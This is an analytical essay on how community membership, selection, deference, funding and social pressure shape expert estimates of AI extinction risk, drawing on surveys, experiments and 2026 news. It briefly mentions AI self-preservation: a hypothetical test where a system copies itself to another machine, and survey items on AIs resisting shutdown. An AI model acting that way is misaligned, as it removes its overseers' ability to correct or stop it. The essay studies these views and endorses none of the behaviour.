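The objection has less force against the skin cream and gun tables, because participants had to say what the table showed, whatever they believed about guns. But prior beliefs can still affect the answers without group loyalty. Someone who adds up his bills and gets a ridiculous total will rightly check his sums, because such a total is more likely to be a mistake. Similarly, someone who thinks gun bans obviously reduce crime will look again at a table that seems to show the opposite, and find that his first reading was wrong. If the table seems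 to agree with him, he won't check. Kahan describes the same behavior but attributes it to loyalty.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand followed this up in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Across three studies, they asked people what they already believed about an issue and adjusted for those beliefs. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but it affected better reasoners no more than anyone else. Better reasoners did rely more on their prior beliefs. This could explain why people who know a lot of science disagree so much about climate change. They may more consistently judge new information by what they already believe, which can look like partisanship.

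Kahan's account suggests the reply that people got many of their prior beliefs from their group, so adjusting for those beliefs would remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. This is a reasonable point, but the experiments measured how people handle a new piece of evidence on one day, and they can't show how someone came to believe in gun control 20 years earlier.

Another reply is that some of the effect remains after adjusting for participants' prior beliefs. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, this adjustment reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Having an answer that matched one's prior beliefs added a further 6 points. So identity seems to matter in addition to prior belief. However, a survey question captures only part of what someone believes about gun control, and whatever it misses could show up as an effect of identity.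 Yu and Opfer's result is another reason for caution, because greater numeracy was associated with more bias when they compared people by prior attitude, but not when they compared them by political identity. To get a firmer answer, researchers have to change what is at stake for people's identity without changing their prior beliefs.

The evidence so far suggests that identity has a small effect on top of a larger disagreement about the facts, at least in American politics. A gap between two groups that started from different beliefs doesn't justify inferring a much larger effect of identity.

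### Do some people update less than others?

Psychologists have also argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two are about equally rigid, or the extremes on both sides are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought all three camps together to design a test they could agree on. The team included Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments. They listed 44 ways that earlier studies had measured rigidity and threw out any that a team member thought was unfair. The only one left was how far people update when they see evidence.

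They ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 US participants in total. Participants read political statements, such as a claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read that research at a named university supported the statement, and rated it again. Each statement that favored the left was matched with a similar one that favored the right.

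Most people moved toward the evidence, with 54% to 68% raising their rating, depending on the topic, and 11% to 25% lowering it. Politics made very little difference. Liberals moved an average of 20 points and conservatives 18 in the first study, and 15 and 13 in the second. People one standard deviation above average in extremism moved only 1 to 1.5 points less than the average person. The team agreed on these numbers but accepted that two of the camps could each claim them as support. The effects mostly ran in the direction the first camp had predicted, but they were small enough for the second camp to treat as no effect.

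This is encouraging because it suggests that people with strong views can be reached. But Bowes and colleagues chose universities that the left and right trusted about equally, so participants had little reason to dismiss the source. In the AI debate, people often start by disagreeing about which sources to trust. The survey was also anonymous, so participants' friends would never find out if they changed their minds. Some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. Nobody checked whether they still held their new views a month later.

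The study also measured how much each group updated overall, and its main results don't separate welcome from unwelcome evidence. Liberals and conservatives could update equally on average and still both favor their own side. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that one political group is much more closed-minded than another, but weaker evidence about identity-protective cognition.

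### Does professional training help?

Almost everyone in these studies was a member of the public, whereas many of the people who argue about AI risk work on it full time. The nearest parallel is the "situation sense" experiment, in which Kahan and colleagues compared 253 judges and 217 lawyers with 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges and lawyers did not divide along political lines when they interpreted ambiguous laws, although they did over climate change and marijuana.

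One of their problems was about a law against littering. A group had left reusable water containers in the desert, and participants had to decide whether this broke the law. Some read that the water was for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a fence to keep them out. The legal question is the same in both cases. Members of the public tended to answer it differently depending on how they felt about the people who left the water, but judges mostly didn't.

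"Situation sense" is the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's phrase for an experienced lawyer's ability to see what kind of case she is looking at and which facts matter. She develops it by working through hundreds of cases and having other lawyers correct her mistakes. On this account, the judges had learned to see a question about the meaning of "litter", to which the border was irrelevant, so they didn't need willpower to suppress their politics.

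A less flattering explanation is also possible. A judge's standing among other judges depends partly on looking impartial, so she may have resisted one group's pull because she belonged to another group that would think less of her for giving in. If so, training protects people's judgment only when their profession rewards impartiality. A profession that rewarded alarm or calm would push its members toward that instead.

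AI researchers have settled standards for some questions. Suppose a company reports that its system copied itself to another machine during a test. Researchers with very different views on extinction could probably agree on whether the instructions had encouraged this, whether the test was realistic and whether someone else could repeat it. Their training should help them with these questions much as it helped the judges. But they have no agreed method for deciding how much the result should change the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. One researcher may see an early warning and another a bug, and there is no body of past cases to show which it is.

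Even where standards exist, people seem to take a long time to absorb them. The law students had already learned a good deal of law, but they were nearly as biased as the public. AI safety is a young field, and many people who work in it have been there for only a few years. They also haven't all had the same training. Liberal and conservative judges studied the same cases at law school and have spent their careers answering each other's arguments in the same terms. A machine learning researcher, a superforecaster and a LessWrong regular learned to think about evidence in different places, and each can sincerely believe that the others were trained for a different question.

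## How closely do experts' views on AI risk follow the community they belong to?

If views on AI risk follow community lines, it should be possible to guess a person's answers from where they work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of the people Field wrote to had published machine learning papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of those who did were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or AI safety. These are their average answers to four of the statements:

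| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but the safety researchers differed considerably from both groups on the first two statements. Probably only seven safety researchers answered, since each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

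Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. People can reasonably think that a risk is exaggerated and still deserves attention, but those who do don't clearly belong to either camp.

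Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted more powerful AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should worry.

These clusters aren't much evidence of tribalism, because the beliefs in each one support each other. If AIs have no goals, they won't resist being turned off, and there is less to fear. American politics looks tribal because people's opinions go together even when they have no logical connection, such as opinions on whether the climate is warming and whether gun bans reduce crime. One statement in Field's survey comes close to testing whether unrelated beliefs go together in this way. It said that some AIs may have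 a welfare of their own that we should care about. Overall, 57% agreed, and respondents' answers had little correlation with their other beliefs. The safety researchers agreed more strongly than everyone else, by about a point, but there were only seven of them.

### What machine learning researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the rounds from 2022 (738 people, a 17% response rate) and 2023 (2,778 people, 15%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the project collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026.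 It invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It excluded some of these replies because it had invited the wrong person.

One question asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Most people give round numbers, so the median can jump this much when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47% of those who got this question gave at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did across three versions of the question.

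The 2024 answers also varied widely. About half the researchers gave less than 10%, while 26% gave at least 25%. Knowing that someone publishes at these venues therefore tells you very little about their estimate. This spread also means that machine learning researchers have no obvious shared position to be loyal to, although smaller groups within the field might.

Small changes in wording affect survey answers about as much as a year of AI progress. In 2023, some participants got a narrower question, which covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI systems. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than an outcome that includes it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the different versions all got similar answers. That is fair if the point is that most researchers don't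 dismiss the risk, but a factor of two is as large as some of the gaps people point to between communities.

Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% would correspond to only about 34% of the people invited. In the earlier rounds, Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and giving few hints about the content in advance. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they couldn't directly compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

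Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the one led from University College London, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This gives a different impression from the AI Impacts results but is compatible with them, because a researcher can put extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 43% to 46% said this of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

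In a newer survey, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is similar to the AI Impacts figure, but many events would count as a catastrophe without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. The survey is also too small to show whether the alarming incidents of summer 2026 changed many minds.

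### Estimates by community

Most surveys cover only one community and use their own wording. The table below uses letters for four different questions, and only rows with the same letter are comparable:

- **A:** Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?
- **B:** If machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, will the long-run effect be extremely bad, for example human extinction?
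- **C:** Will AI cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline?
- **D:** Will the future be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended?

| Community | Year asked | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | A | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | A | 2% |
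| AI experts | 2022 | A | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | A | 4.75% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2019 | B | 2% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | B | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | B | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | C | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2024 | C | 10% |
| People working on long-term AI topics | 2021 | D | 10% or more |

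The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio. The figures for questions A, B and C in earlier years come from Grace and colleagues, who also collected results from other teams. The last row is a lower limit from a survey of people at organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which 91% of respondents gave at least 10%.

The four rows for question A give the best comparison, because one team asked every group the same thing in the same year. The existential risk experts' median, expressed as odds, is about 13 times the superforecasters'. But there were only 15 existential risk experts, and the margin of error on their median runs from 1.9% to 14%. The ranges for the three expert groups all overlap. The superforecasters' range, from 0.1% to 0.75%, falls entirely below those of the existential risk experts and the nuclear and biological risk experts, so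 both gaps are clear. It overlaps slightly with the AI experts' range, which starts at 0.49%.

The AI experts' 3% and the machine learning researchers' 10% don't show that one group is much more worried, because question C has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive without power. How a question is presented can matter even more than what it covers. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

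Rationalists and effective altruists are missing from the table because their surveys cover different questions. The LessWrong survey has long included a question about the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, from any cause, that kills more than 90% of people. The Effective Altruism Survey covers how much priority respondents think different causes deserve. Both surveys mainly reach people who follow the community closely enough to see the invitation, so they probably miss many who are no longer involved.

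Policy people don't have their own row either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT panel of 272 experts that included policy advisers and government staff. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. However, more than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and humanity could lose many times that much without coming close to extinction.

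There is also little good evidence about employees of the leading AI companies. They publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so they are probably underrepresented in its latest survey. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on the nonprofit Palisade Research's published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that most of those who agreed to talk had something to say.

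### Did people join because they agreed?

The simplest explanation for a community that is worried about AI risk is that worried people joined it. Most philosophers who specialize in religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't, and few people would attribute this difference to peer pressure within the field.

Selection alone can create a large gap between communities. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 machine learning students are seriously worried about AI risk. Half of the worried students take jobs in AI safety, and so do 1% of the other 900. The safety field gains 59 people, of whom 50 (85%) are worried. Of the 941 who go elsewhere, 50 (5%) are worried. A survey would find this gap even though nobody had changed their mind or felt any pressure to.

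This explanation fits safety researchers much better than machine learning researchers as a whole. Someone who began a PhD in computer vision in 2012 was probably not thinking about extinction. Selection could still work in the other direction if researchers leave the field after becoming worried. Separating selection from influence would require surveying the same people before they joined and again several years later, but the surveys here all measure views at a single point in time.

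### Did the group change their minds?

If colleagues pull each other toward a shared view, people who have been in a field longer should be closer to it. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. This counts against a strong influence that builds up over a career, but it doesn't rule out a quick one, since a student could absorb a laboratory's views in the first few months.

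Social pressure could also affect what researchers say without changing what they think. About half of them give at least a 10% chance of disaster in surveys, yet people at most machine learning conferences don't seem to think their work might end civilization. Some researchers may be hiding their fears from colleagues, which would be preference falsification. Others may have no settled belief and write down 10% because the survey requires a number. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were faster than it is now, and the same share said slower. Either explanation could fit this split.

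In the 2023 survey, only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Someone who has barely considered a question has no position to protect, so identity-protective cognition is more plausible among the minority who regularly argue about AI risk. These surveys provide little separate data on that group.

### Do they know different things?

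Communities might also disagree because their members have read different things. Field asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) Of those who knew the term, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

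Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Grace and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at -0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

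Knowing the vocabulary is partly a sign of membership. Field also asked about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A person who knows that phrase has probably spent time around rationalists, so identity could explain the result as well as information could. But people can hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, and the three professional groups gave similar answers. The groups differed far more over whether people could turn such an AI off.

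If skeptics only lacked information, giving them some should change their views. Field had participants read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. No text produced a statistically significant change in opinion. Field suggests that people may be defensive, but only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute excerpt is also a poor substitute for the years of reading that separate these groups.

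Each side can accuse the other of ignorance, and which one looks uninformed depends on who chooses the questions. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. The safety researchers in Field's study did know slightly less than others about some machine learning concepts.

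### Were they trained to weigh evidence differently?

Two people can read the same paper and disagree about what kind of evidence counts. Field borrows a distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which are likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and will consider thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology. An abstract argument for extinction may barely change an engineer's estimate of the risk, because she has seen many elegant arguments fail when tested.

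Some of Field's respondents objected to the readings on these grounds. One complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama in place of evidence. They could have been sincerely applying their scientific training or looking for a reason to dismiss a conclusion they didn't like. Telling which would require knowing whether the same people are equally strict about graphs that suggest AI is safe, which Field didn't test.

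Background also seems to matter among people who publish at the same conferences. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who did it in North America. This difference might come from their education, the news they read or the attitudes to technology they grew up with. The finding is about when such machines will arrive, which is a separate question from how dangerous they will be.

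People who expect faster AI progress don't necessarily expect disaster. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than experts did. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster in spring 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The two groups gave almost identical forecasts of how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours. The 2022 panels were different, but the results suggest that superforecasters' lower extinction estimates don't come just from expecting AI to improve slowly.

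## What does it cost to change one's view inside each community?

People who work on AI risk have described many rewards and penalties for their views, including grants, jobs, party invitations and mockery. Almost all of this evidence is testimony, news reporting or description of how the communities operate. It can show that a pressure exists, but nobody has measured how much any of these pressures changes a person's estimate of the risk.

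### How worried communities recruit and fund

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. The team examined four sites where this culture forms: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

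One imagined example is a computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and picks a career in which she can reduce the risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers that members post online. Nobody tells her what to believe. But if she had decided in her first month that the risk was small, she would have lost only a few free evenings, whereas five years later she might lose a career plan, her references and many of her friends.

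Ahmed and colleagues also point to the role of donors such as the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022. Applicants have an obvious reason to share a donor's worries. The fund closed within a year, when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still strong afterwards, which suggests that money isn't the only thing holding it together.

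The study is good evidence that the community has ways of rewarding belief in AI risk, but much weaker evidence that members believe in the risk because of the rewards. Epidemiologists also have student groups, shared reading lists, prizes and a few big funders, and nearly all of them think epidemics are dangerous, but that doesn't show they think so because of the rewards. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. According to the notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks a self-reproducing urgency props the community up. Her stance doesn't make the study's description wrong, but a sympathetic observer might have paid more attention to how often members disagree.

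Rationalists disagree a lot about AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct" (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*). Brennan has friends who work at the AI company Anthropic and others who consider it part of the problem, and these friendships have survived the disagreement. But both groups of friends seem to accept that AI could be extremely dangerous and to disagree about what to do, so Brennan's account doesn't show how the same guests would treat someone who had stopped worrying.

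Members criticize each other for sounding too calm. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the letter and reprinted a harsh review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused the signers of "softpedaling". Soares described experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. This leaves out the superforecasters, whose median estimate was far below 2%, and a large share of machine learning researchers. Soares was making a rhetorical point, but a newcomer who took it literally would conclude that 2% is the lowest respectable estimate. Mowshowitz thought part of the review was too harsh and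 said so in the same post, apparently without fear of offending Soares.

### Is it a secular religion?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much broader criticism. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the people pursuing it use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres told Religion News Service that the bundle amounts to a secular religion, with its own versions of immortality, paradise and final judgment. On this view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up belong to rival branches of the same religion.

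If Torres is right, a member who gives up the belief that AI will transform the world should lose about as much as someone who leaves a church. Torres is in a position to know, since Torres wrote alongside leading transhumanists in the early 2010s, then left and became an "ardent apostate". But people who leave a movement angrily tend to remember it differently from those who stay or drift away, and one departure can't show what the typical member would lose.

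Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replied that the theory is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Brennan objects that the acronym groups rationalists with the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates think AI could kill everyone or make people immortal. The objection is strong if the bundle means a set of beliefs about AI, but weaker if it means a group of people who read the same books and care intensely about each other's opinions. Brennan, who remarks that Lutherans hate other kinds of Lutherans the most, concedes some of the second reading.

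The critics have their own community. Lazar says that Gebru and Torres attack people on social media for disagreeing with them, and that this has discouraged serious engagement with their theory. Torres answered that the theory is new and increasingly used by scholars, and that its subject is a good reason to be upset. Lazar's complaint is one opponent's account, but if it is accurate, an AI ethics researcher who began to take extinction seriously would have reason to keep quiet about it, just as a rationalist might after deciding that extinction is very unlikely.

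Worried people also face ridicule from accelerationists. In 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, Andreessen called those who preach AI doom an "apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of the murderer Charles Manson. Safety advocates had overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Comparisons like this may discourage outsiders from voicing concern, but they could easily make members of the safety community more loyal to it.

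### Deference

Effective altruists have argued on their forum for years about deference, which means adopting someone else's view because that person knows more. Deferring to specialists is often sensible, but it causes trouble when other people can't tell that someone is deferring.

Suppose nine people in a reading group would each put the risk at 5% on their own reasoning, and a respected tenth member puts it at 50%. The nine give his estimate as much weight as their own, so each reports 27.5%. The group's average is now about 30%, but it would have been 9.5% if everyone had relied only on their own reasoning. A newcomer who hears ten people say 27.5% or more will think the case for high risk has persuaded all of them, even though it has persuaded only one.

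Deference can make some answers easier to give than others. A junior researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 30% is repeating what senior people think and doesn't have to explain herself. If she says 1%, she has to explain why she disagrees with people who may read her next grant application. In a university laboratory where the professor laughs at talk of extinction, a student who says 30% has to explain why.

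Forum members try to limit double counting by asking each other for an "independent impression", meaning what a person would believe if she gave no weight to other people's opinions, separately from the estimate she would bet on. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) similarly asked AI safety specialists, in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. This helps, but it can't fully undo a group's influence, because people build their models of the world from essays and conversations that the group supplied.

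### Do the norms about changing one's mind work?

Rationalists have several customs that should make it easier to change one's mind. In his early essays, Yudkowsky urges readers to admit large mistakes at once instead of conceding them little by little. Members state their beliefs as probabilities, so they can move from 20% to 15% without changing sides. Many also cite *Keep Your Identity Small*, a 2009 essay in which the programmer and investor Paul Graham argues that people reason badly about anything that has become part of their identity, and should therefore adopt as few labels as possible. This advice is harder to follow for people whose income depends on the label.

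People do use these customs in public. On the day of the employees' letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the scenario *AI 2027*, posted revised odds for how governments and companies will handle advanced AI. He marked the changes in color and warned that the odds were guesses. Mowshowitz described him as substantially more optimistic. But Kokotajlo became more hopeful because others had moved toward his concerns, which is a welcome kind of update. His case is little guide to what would happen to a member who became more hopeful because she no longer found the arguments for danger convincing.

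Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, came closer to rewarding that kind of change. In 2023 it ran an essay contest for arguments that could change its views on AI risk and on when transformative AI will arrive, and paid six winners a total of $225,000. Most of the winning essays, which it also publicized, gave reasons to expect less danger or a longer wait. But the prizes were one-time payments, and a grantee who reached the same conclusions might still wonder whether the funder would renew her salary.

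According to *From paperclips to bombs*, a LessWrong post about how the site's members discuss AI risk, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit with community standards. Users then vote posts up or down, and votes from users with more points count for more. This keeps out a lot of poor writing, but it also gives established members the most say over what everyone reads. Since 2022, though, users have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so a well-argued comment can earn points from people who reject its conclusion.

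The site would be a good place to test whether the norms work. A researcher could collect posts in which people announce a change in their estimate of AI risk, match the posts for length and quality, and compare the votes they received depending on whether the writer became more or less worried. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The best evidence for the norms comes from forecasting tournaments, in which accurate forecasters tend to revise their estimates often and by small amounts. But the organizers could check those forecasts against outcomes, which nobody can yet do with estimates for 2100.

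Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One such strength is that a professor can usually annoy her closest colleagues and still publish, because strangers review her papers and her university keeps paying her.

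### Forecasters and policy staff

Forecasters and policy people have left far fewer first-hand accounts of changing their views. An unusual estimate for 2100 can't hurt a forecaster's score yet, but it might affect whether their peers consider them sensible.

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, and that critics suggested these fellows were steering lawmakers toward distant dangers. A staff member who came to Washington through such a fellowship could hurt her standing with colleagues by expressing concern, because they may attribute it to her funding, or hurt her career by dropping it, because her mentors and many of her job prospects come from the same network. One reporting project can establish that this bind exists but not how many people it affects.

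### Ridicule in machine learning

For a long time, machine learning researchers were more likely to be mocked for worrying about AI risk than for not worrying. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known researchers, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem was too remote to work on, but a student listening would also have learned that people who worried about it were likely to be laughed at. Bengio's account of looking the other way describes the same period from within the field.

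Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, gives a blunter account in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). He says people avoided speaking publicly for a very long time because they were "very scared" of seeming too alarmist or too extreme. As a campaigner, he benefits from the impression that many experts secretly agree with him. The surveys are compatible with his account, but they can't distinguish researchers who hid their fears from those who had hardly thought about the subject.

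The stigma weakened in May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After that, a researcher who raised the subject could point to some of the most famous people in the field. Part of the rise in expressed concern since then may come from people who were already worried and now feel safe saying so.

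### What company staff stand to lose

AI companies pay very well. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that their researchers can get billion-dollar pay packages, though very few people can be earning close to that much. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public within a year, which could make many more employees rich.

An employee of an AI company can think AI might kill everyone and still collect her salary and shares. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, but her private opinion is no more likely to cause one than the schoolteacher's. The belief hurts her financially only if she acts on it, by resigning or saying something her employer won't forgive.

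Acting on one's views can be very costly. In 2024 Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

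Money may more subtly affect what people believe about their own employer. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and builds it anyway needs a reason to stay, and the easiest is that a less careful company would otherwise build it first. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said almost the same thing. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarizes his account, in which many OpenAI staff haven't grasped what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel compelled to race. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

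The argument for staying at an AI company may be correct, since a careful company could make the outcome safer. But it also lets a worried employee keep her job, her friends and her shares. If money distorts judgment at these companies, it might therefore affect employees' p(doom) less than it affects their views on whether their own company should stop.

### The 2026 employees' letter

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows how much easier speaking out had become by then. Early copies carry 1,171 names, and the count soon passed 1,200. The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated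 AI development.

Most of the signatories probably lost little by signing. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply when Gold (2026) asked them for *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

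The request was also mild. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers didn't ask any company to slow down now, and quotes a policy advocate who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left out the full extent of the danger so that more people could sign, and he approves. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what the signer believes about extinction.

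Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, estimated signing rates on the day the letter appeared, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about five times the rate of Google's. They may have felt safer because their chief executive had signed, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and the organizers may have had more contacts there. The low rates don't show that the other employees disagreed, since the staff totals include people in sales and accounting, and some employees may never have seen the letter.

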